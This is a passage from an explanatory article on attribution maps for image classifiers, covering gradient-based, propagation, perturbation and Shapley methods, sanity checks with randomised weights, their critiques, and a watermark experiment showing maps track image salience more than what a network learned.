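# Limitations of attribution maps as explanations of image classifiers

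## What an attribution map is and how it is computed

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as tabby cat, fire engine or Alzheimer's disease. Today the classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose weights come from training on labelled examples. The scores come with no explanation. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that assigns a brain scan an 89 per cent probability of Alzheimer's disease. A doctor can't base a treatment on that number alone, because it doesn't show which part of the scan raised it.

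An attribution map is one of the most common attempts to explain an image classifier's score. It gives each pixel a number for how much it mattered to the score, and people usually view the numbers as a heatmap laid over the image.

The terminology is inconsistent. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, list "saliency map", "interpretation map" and "heatmap" as names for the same object, and choose "attribution map" for an array with the same dimensions as the input, possibly after resizing. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, found researchers using "attribution", "relevance", "importance", "contribution", "sensitivity" and "saliency" interchangeably for the values in the map. But sensitivity and contribution are different quantities, and confusing them is probably the easiest way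 to misread a map.

### Model, input and settings

Write $f(x)$ for the score of one class on an image $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ pixels. An attribution method is then a function

$$A(f, x; s) = (A_1, \dots, A_d),$$

where $s$ stands for the settings, meaning everything the user must choose before the method can run. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use nearly this definition in a survey of the field. Their settings include the reference image, the route from the reference to the actual image, and the way of "removing" a pixel. They conclude that no method is free of such assumptions.

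An attribution map is meant to show how much each pixel mattered to one class score, for one image and one model. Its definition does not refer to the disease or animal itself. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give the example of a classifier that can diagnose Alzheimer's disease from the medial temporal lobe alone. Its maps would leave the other regions dark, but that would not show that the disease spares them.

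Saying that a pixel "mattered" also implies a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. It isn't obvious what an image "without" a pixel would be, so many methods need a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for the absence of information and is often all black. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) adds the usual requirement that the model should give the baseline a score near zero.

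### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two quantities with an example about money. Suppose two investments $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce a total capital after ten years of

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The partial derivatives of the final capital with respect to the two investments are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second. These derivatives measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed a little. Contribution is how much of the actual output came from each input. If the investor had put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second, the final capital would be \$115,000, with \$105,000 from the first and \$10,000 from the second. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore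 gives the opposite order from ranking them by sensitivity, though both rankings are correct.

Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with language models, keeps the term "sensitivity" but calls contributions "saliency", although "saliency map" in the image literature usually means a map of sensitivities. Someone who wants to fool a classifier with a barely visible change to the image needs sensitivities, while a doctor who wants to know why a particular scan scored high needs contributions.

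The units differ too. A sensitivity is a rate, in score per unit of pixel brightness, while a contribution is an amount of score. So only for contributions does it make sense to ask that they add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} A_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The literature calls this property completeness. Some of the methods below have it and some don't.

### Methods built on the gradient

The oldest method in common use for deep networks is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight tells how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives:

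$$A_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

One pass of backpropagation, which computes derivatives layer by layer from the output back to the input, produces the whole map. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude, while other versions keep the sign. A high value means only that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, which is a reasonable guess about trained networks but doesn't follow from the formula.

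The gradient can miss an input's contribution entirely, a problem usually called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the one-input function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

SmoothGrad goes after a different nuisance, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

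$$A_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The result is an average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the image, and the user sets the size of the neighbourhood through $\sigma$. Sarpong and Commey note that, with enough samples, this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model. Strictly speaking, the map therefore describes a smoother function than the classifier. A common variant averages absolute values instead, and its result isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

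Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass. Most image networks apply the function $\max(0, z)$, called a ReLU, at each unit. Ordinary backpropagation lets a derivative $R$ through a ReLU only where the unit's input $z$ was positive. The guided version also demands that the derivative itself be positive:

$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0]\;R_{\text{above}}.$$

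This produces cleaner pictures, but it is harder to say exactly what they measure. They roughly show sensitivity with the negative signals removed at every layer, which is no longer the derivative of $f$. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways can receive different maps.

### Methods that divide up the score

Gradient times input carries the investment calculation over to networks:

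$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. This is exact for a linear model with no constant term but only an approximation for a nonlinear one. If the score has saturated and no longer responds to small changes in a pixel, that pixel still gets zero, even if it contributed to the score.

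Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs this by averaging the rate over the whole journey from the baseline to the image:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

Completeness holds here, and the argument is short:

- Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line.
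- By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over pixels of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative at that point.
- Integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$, and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the attributions.

In the saturation example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average derivative is 1/2, and 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in the output. For a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

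They also claimed, too strongly, that methods that integrate gradients along some path are the only ones to satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples to these uniqueness claims and proves replacements with different axioms. One added axiom is, roughly, that attributions must not be negative if the score never falls on the way from baseline to image. Integrated gradients therefore has a special status only relative to axioms that one may or may not want.

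Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no derivatives. It starts with the score at the output, calls it relevance, and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, it put $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ into that unit, and it gets back a proportional share of the relevance $R_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j.$$

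The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values at the bottom add up to the score at the top. One practical trouble is that the denominator can come close to zero. The ε-rule adds a small constant to it, at the price of losing a little relevance on the way. The β-rule handles positive and negative inputs separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( (1 + \beta) \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j.$$

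When β = 0, LRP keeps only the positive contributions, and Böhle and colleagues used that value for most of their work on brain scans. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's ε-rule gives the same attributions as gradient times input when ε is negligible and the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images for many years, turns the picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Let $F^k(u)$ be the value of the $k$-th grid at position $u$ in a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, with $Z$ positions per grid. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and drops whatever is negative:

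$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_u \frac{\partial f}{\partial F^k(u)}, \qquad A(u) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k F^k(u)\Big).$$

Grad-CAM's last step enlarges this small map to the size of the image. The enlarged map shows which coarse regions contain patterns that raise the class score, but its values don't add up to that score. Its smooth blobs come from the enlargement.

### Methods that alter the image and look again

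Occlusion is the easiest method to explain to an outsider. Cover part of the image with a grey patch $P$, run the classifier again, and record the drop:

$$A_P = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } P \text{ covered}).$$

Occlusion covers one region of the image with a patch, measures how much the score drops, then moves the patch and repeats. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues credit the method to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The user must choose the patch's size, its colour and how far it moves each time. Ancona and colleagues show that when the patch is a single pixel and the baseline is zero, occlusion equals the pixel's value times an average derivative, as integrated gradients does. Integrated gradients takes that average while raising all the pixels together from the baseline, whereas occlusion changes one pixel and holds the others at their original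 values.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers many regions at once, in many combinations. It cuts the image into $d$ patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and greys out random subsets of them. A mask $m$ of zeros and ones records which superpixels remain, and $x^m$ is the altered image. LIME then fits a simple linear model $g(m) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j m_j$ to the classifier's scores by minimising

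$$\sum_m \pi(m)\,\big(f(x^m) - g(m)\big)^2,$$

where the weight $\pi(m)$ is larger for altered images closer to the original, for instance $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ at distance $D$. Usually only a fixed number of coefficients may differ from zero. The coefficients $\phi_j$ are the map. They describe the best linear imitation of the classifier near this image, which is a sort of contribution, though how good the imitation is varies from case to case.

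Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to split a joint payoff among players. Here the players are pixels or superpixels. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present and the baseline fills in for the rest. Add the inputs one at a time in some order, note how much the score rises when input $i$ arrives, and average over all possible orders:

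$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs. The fraction is just the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. Shapley values satisfy completeness, because in any single order the steps add up to the whole climb from baseline to image. The cost is horrendous. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. In practice people use superpixels, sampling or both. One popular shortcut, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights that makes the coefficients come out as Shapley values.

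### One small function, several answers

Take a "network" with two inputs and one ReLU:

$$f(a, b) = \max(0,\, 2a + b - 1), \qquad a = b = 1.$$

The output is 2, and it is 0 at the baseline $a = b = 0$, so there are 2 units of output to explain.

The gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 1), and since both inputs equal 1, gradient times input is also (2, 1). Integrated gradients averages the gradient as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. If $\alpha$ is their shared value, the gradient is zero until $3\alpha = 1$ and (2, 1) for the remaining two thirds of the path, which gives (4/3, 2/3). For occlusion, removing $a$ lowers the output from 2 to 0 and removing $b$ lowers it from 2 to 1, so the attributions are (2, 1). Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If $a$ comes first, it adds 1 and then $b$ adds 1. If $b$ comes first, it adds nothing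 and then $a$ adds 2. The averages are 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

| Method | Input $a$ | Input $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

All five rows correctly describe the same output of 2, but only the rows for Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to it. The gradient is a pair of rates, so its entries need not sum to the output. Alone, $a$ produces 1 and $b$ produces 0, so one unit of the output appears only when both are present. Occlusion attributes that whole unit to each of them, which makes its total too high. Shapley values split the unit evenly, and integrated gradients gives a third of it to $a$ and two thirds to $b$.

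LRP's result depends on how the rule treats the constant −1. If the constant receives a share of the relevance, the inputs get (2, 1) and the constant gets −1. If the rule divides the 2 units between the inputs alone, they get (4/3, 2/3). LIME's result depends on how it weights the four on-off combinations of the inputs. Equal weights give (1.5, 0.5), while halving the weight for each input removed gives (5/3, 2/3).

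Two attribution methods can agree on the total and still divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

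Sensitivity and contribution also differ on real scans. Böhle and colleagues trained a convolutional network on scans from Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, reached an accuracy of about 88 per cent on test scans, and drew maps with both guided backpropagation and LRP. On average, the guided backpropagation maps were strong in both patients and healthy people, and strongest on the scans that the network got wrong. This makes sense for a measure of sensitivity, since small changes to the input can easily change a borderline output. The LRP maps showed much more relevance in patients, but part of that contrast follows from the method, because the relevance in each map adds up to the Alzheimer's score and healthy people mostly had low scores.

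### Four limits

Böhle and colleagues ended their study with a list of limitations of heatmaps, which Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues discussed three years later in their guide to the field. Both groups wrote about brain scans, which are made up of voxels (three-dimensional pixels), but most of the limitations apply to heatmaps in general.

1. There is no ground truth, no independently known correct map to compare with. Researchers mostly judge maps by eye. In medicine they can ask whether a map highlights regions that the disease is known to affect, such as the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that one can nearly always find some machine learning paper that supports one's map, and advise checking against established clinical references.
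2. Maps change with the method and its settings, such as β in LRP. Böhle and colleagues found their own maps fairly robust to β, but state the limit all the same. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add the scale used for display, and say that a slight change in any of these can significantly alter the interpretation.
3. A map marks where something mattered and leaves out why, and it doesn't show how pixels act together. A bright hippocampus could reflect shrinkage or an unusual shape. It could also be that a pattern there counts as evidence only if some other structure appears elsewhere in the brain. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues put the same point in terms of pixels: one with a low attribution by itself may have a huge effect in combination with another.
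4. What a map means depends on how good the classifier is. Böhle and colleagues advise reading each map as an indication of where one specific network finds evidence. For a badly trained network, that need not correlate at all with real signs of disease.

Böhle and colleagues still consider attribution maps useful, even for weak classifiers and small samples, because a map may reveal that the classifier relies on noise or imaging artefacts. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues call using an interpretability method "usually a good thing" for much the same reason. They advise stating the exact method and all its settings, reporting whether the images come from the training or the test set and whether the classifier got them right, and comparing several methods. For beginners working with brain images, they suggest the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, largely because these have so few settings.

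## Why a map that looks right may say little about the model

People check a classifier by comparing its answers with labels, but they have no such labels for an attribution map. A photograph labeled "dog" doesn't come with a record of which pixels a particular network used to classify it, and nobody can work that out from the photograph alone, because it depends on the network's weights.

Suppose that two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equally bright in every image of a dataset, and that the right class score is simply that brightness. The functions

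$$f = x_1, \qquad f = x_2, \qquad f = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$$

then give the same score on every image, and training could produce any of them. Yet the score comes from the first pixel alone in one network, from the second alone in another, and from both equally in the last. Neither the images nor the labels can show which map is right. Photographs are full of looser versions of this. A dog's ears, its fur and the lawn under it all help to predict "dog", and training adjusts the weights until the labels come out right, whichever of them the network uses. A person would point to the animal. The network may rely on the lawn, or on a texture that no person would notice, and finding this out is the reason for making a map in the first place.

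The answer is unknown even to someone who can read all the network's weights, because a list of millions of weights doesn't include how much each pixel mattered. Even complete knowledge of a function doesn't determine a single map. The function $\max(0, 2a + b - 1)$ is fully known, yet the five methods applied to it above gave three different answers.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Without a correct map to compare with, people judge a map by whether it looks right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to images. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who understood the model well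 enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against using human annotations to test faithfulness, because annotations record what a model should do, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too.

If a network recognises dogs by the lawn around them, an accurate attribution map will highlight the grass, which makes the attribution method look as if it failed. Someone who chooses between methods by appearance will reject it for one that highlights the dog, even though the network didn't rely on the dog.

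An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to interpret a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. But they don't expect any method to be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness than keep producing counterexamples.

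A map's plausibility has some value as evidence. An accurate dog classifier probably uses the dog, so a good method should produce a map centred on it. But a method that highlights prominent objects regardless of the network would also produce such a map. The map is evidence about the network only if a different network would have produced a different map, and researchers can test this without any ground truth.

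### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea. In the first, they took a trained network, replaced the weights of its output layer with random numbers, and recomputed the map for the same image. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until every layer was random. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. If the map stays the same after the weights are randomised, it can't depend on what the network had learned.

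In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues destroyed the relation between images and labels by shuffling the training labels at random. They trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. The network could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

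They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways:

- Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They computed it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps by their means, variances and covariance.
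- A third measure compares histograms of gradients, which record the directions of local changes in brightness.

As a calibration, they compared real maps with random noise, and all these measures came out close to zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel with a guided backpropagation map. Across all the networks and datasets, randomising the weights left the maps from these two methods almost unchanged. For example, guided backpropagation produced virtually the same map for a network trained to estimate children's age from bone X-rays as for a copy of that network with completely random weights.

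Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's top layers. The rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost at once when signs were included. The absolute values stayed correlated, and the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after many layers had been randomised. Training on shuffled labels also changed the signs but preserved the shape of the digit or garment. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of the field, counts only two methods as having fully passed. It reproduces Adebayo and colleagues' maps of a handwritten zero, in which most methods give much the same picture for the properly trained network and the one trained on random labels.

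### The comparison with edge detection

An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image, using no classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps and found them strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and related methods. The edges often fall on the object, so a viewer who already knows the class can easily read them as the reason for the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias.

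They explain the likeness with a network of one layer, which slides a small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A one-dimensional version is easy to work through. Take a row of pixels that goes from dark to bright,

$$1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,$$

and imagine that it continues evenly on both sides. Let the filter have the arbitrary, untrained weights $(2, 1, -2)$, so that unit $i$ computes $\max(0,\ 2x_{i-1} + x_i - 2x_{i+1})$. In the dark stretch every unit receives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and is active. In the bright stretch every unit receives 6 + 3 − 6 = 3 and is active too. Only the two units at the step receive negative sums, −3 and −1, and are silent. Each pixel feeds three units, and its gradient is the sum of its weights into those that are active:

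$$1,\ 1,\ -1,\ -2,\ 2,\ 3,\ 1,\ 1.$$

The map is flat over both even stretches and stands out at the edge, although the network has learned nothing. This filter would miss a step from bright to dark, but a layer with many random filters would detect steps in both directions. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that deeper networks behave similarly.

Methods that multiply by the pixel value can produce maps that look right for a simpler reason. Gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a black baseline, assign zero to a black pixel whatever the model's weights are. Multiplying a picture of a white digit on black by pure noise gives a result that still looks like the digit. The plain gradient does not have this particular problem because it is not multiplied by the pixel value $x_i$.

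### What later work left of these checks

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied to an early workshop version of the checks. Both had helped to invent integrated gradients, so they had a stake in the result, but their point is arithmetical. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are black. These pixels get zero in every map, which raises the rank correlation of absolute values. Even two random positive maps correlate above 0.8 if the same half of their pixels are zero. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps from the trained and randomised networks fell to about 0.4, roughly what two noise maps multiplied by the same digit would give. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. They added that this doesn't make integrated gradients trustworthy, and agreed that the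 pictures need more work because they are what people look at.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used to compare maps from trained and untrained networks. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond to the digit because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps would then agree even if the attribution method were perfect. In causal terms, the choice of task confounds the comparison because it influences both the network and the images used to compare the maps.

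Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one task, each image showed two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the class. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network and only the relevant one for the trained network, just as the plain gradient did. So guided backpropagation does depend on the weights, at least in this task. I think this evidence is limited, because they showed example maps rather than similarity scores, and users apply these methods to ordinary photographs. They conclude that the check may be too weak, since passing it doesn't help anyone choose a method if nearly every method can pass it.

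Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the use of the weight test as a ranking. One lies in the similarity score. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor tiny. A random number generator that ignored both image and network would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps get some of their good marks for being noisy.

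The other fault is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If these layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't make the lake affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. If one of two equally large groups of units has activations at least ten times those of the other, the formula of Binder and colleagues gives the weaker group only about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights. In some networks, skip connections also carry signals past a layer unchanged, and the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. A faithful map should stay partly the same in such cases. Several members of this group had developed LRP, which does poorly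 on the weight test, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on that.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which made the gradient methods look worse and narrowed the gap between methods slightly. The other drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes their entropy $\xi$, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins. The result is the relative rise after complete randomisation,

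$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map of the randomised network. This version placed guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. It isn't a reliable ranking either: in some experiments a purely random map came out ahead of Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP, if only by small margins. All ten methods changed at least somewhat, so Hedström and colleagues let them all pass as sensitive to the weights, but all scored poorly in absolute terms.

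None of these critics disputes the basic requirement that a map should change when what the network has learned changes. A method that never reacts to such changes can't show what a network has learned. The ranking of methods hasn't held up, though, and Binder and colleagues would keep the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test. The warning about judging maps by eye still holds because, whatever the reason for the likeness, a reader with a single map of a digit often can't tell whether the network had learned anything at all.

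### A watermark on cats and dogs

Random weights are an extreme case, since nobody deploys an untrained network. A more practical question is whether maps can distinguish two working networks that have learned different things. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and a translucent white watermark near the top of the picture. They made three versions of the dataset:

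- In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the class.
- In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- In the remaining version, no image had it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts per split, and tested every network on all three kinds of test set. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in per cent, which is the chance that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, so guessing gives 50.

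| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Without watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on the confounded version did best where the watermark predicted the class and lost 13 points where it didn't, so they had clearly learned to use it. A good attribution method should reveal this difference.

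Clark and colleagues took each test image with and without the watermark and computed maps by five methods. These were integrated gradients, LRP with the ε-rule, LRP with the β-rule, Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. From each map they calculated the relative importance of the watermark,

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean of } |A_i| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean of } |A_i| \text{ over the whole image}}.$$

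A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice the importance of the average pixel. They set out five rival hypotheses about what drives this number:

- Informativeness: it is much higher for networks from the confounded version than for the others.
- Suppression: a network may use an uninformative watermark to clean up the pixels it covers, so the balanced version also gives high values, well above those of networks that never met the watermark.
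- Outliers: high values occur mainly when the watermark is new to the network.
- Salience: any image with the watermark gives high values, because the watermark is bright and has sharp edges, and training makes little difference.
- Null: something else is responsible, or a mixture of these.

The results came closest to salience. RIW was near 1 in all cases without the watermark and rose to around 2 for most methods when it was added, including for networks that had no reason to use it. The next table shows the average increase in RIW from adding the watermark, calculated from Clark and colleagues' separate figures for cats and dogs.

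| Method | Confounded | Balanced | Without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.72 | 0.63 | 1.15 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| LRP, β-rule | 1.02 | 0.72 | 1.88 |

An edge filter gives a rise of 0.63, nearly the same as integrated gradients gives for the balanced networks.

Clark and colleagues summarise the contrast with $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45 and 67 per cent, depending on the method, while whether training had been confounded or balanced explained at most 3 per cent. The 3 per cent figure excludes the networks trained without the watermark. When they are included, training explained between 8 and 31 per cent. The calculation also includes the test images without a watermark,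 where training could hardly make a difference. In the table of rises, which is more favourable to the methods, the watermark raised RIW by 14 to 41 per cent more in confounded networks than in balanced ones. This effect is real, but a user with one network and one map has nothing to compare the map with.

Two further experiments suggest that brightness affects attribution. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the networks performed as before. But the watermark now lowered RIW for Gradient SHAP and LRP's ε-rule, and mostly for integrated gradients too, while deconvolution and LRP's β-rule still assigned it more importance. Part of this follows from the formulas, because a baseline of zeros, normally a black image, becomes a white one under the reversed code. In the other experiment, networks separated animals from vehicles in images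 that were darker or brighter than normal. All methods except deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness values of brighter images and less to those of darker ones, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on the test image and little on the model. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because RIW uses absolute values and so can't show whether the watermark raised or lowered the score. For example, a watermark's two pixels might contribute +3 and +3 to the dog score in a confounded network, and +3 and −3 in a balanced one. The watermark adds 6 to the score in the first network and nothing in the second, but the absolute values are identical. Signed maps might therefore separate the networks better, as they did for Sundararajan and Taly's digits. Clark and colleagues dropped the signs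 to measure importance regardless of class, and their result does apply to the many heatmaps that people view without signs.

The other reason is that a network may respond to a mark that was absent from its training data. The networks trained without watermarks fell from 89.8 to 84.7 on the confounded test images, where most of the dogs carried a watermark, so the watermark evidently changed their scores. A faithful map should then highlight it, and the high values in the last column of the table needn't be a fault. The methods are harder to defend on the balanced networks, where they gave the watermark well above average importance even though it barely affected performance. Even there, individual pixels might have large effects that cancel out. Comparing the maps with the change in each image's score when the watermark is added would help to show whether the maps are wrong.

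Clark and colleagues used one kind of network and default settings, and they grant that informativeness and novelty may still play some part. But their result undermines the common inference that a network has learned to use whatever the map highlights. In a well-known case from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a photographer's watermark highlighted in an LRP map of a horse, and the network had learned to use it. On the cat and dog images, a highlighted watermark was almost as prominent when the network had not learned to use it. The highlight is a reason to investigate, for example by removing the watermark and running the classifier again.

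## Testing maps by removing pixels or comparing them with annotations

Randomising a network's weights can reveal that an attribution method's maps don't depend on those weights, but it can't rank two methods whose maps do. To rank them, researchers need to score the maps themselves. They have no ground truth for real photographs, so they instead compare a map with an outline a person has drawn around the object, or remove the pixels the map marks as important and see whether the class score falls.

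### Comparing maps with outlines of objects

Some image collections come with boxes or exact masks around the objects. Three common measures use them:

- The pointing game takes the highest-scoring pixel of each map and counts a hit if it lies on the object. The result is the share of images with a hit.
- The energy-based pointing game divides the sum of the scores on the object by the sum over the whole image.
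- Intersection over union (IoU) keeps only the pixels above some threshold. If $T$ is the set of these pixels and $P$ is the object, the result is $|T \cap P| / |T \cup P|$.

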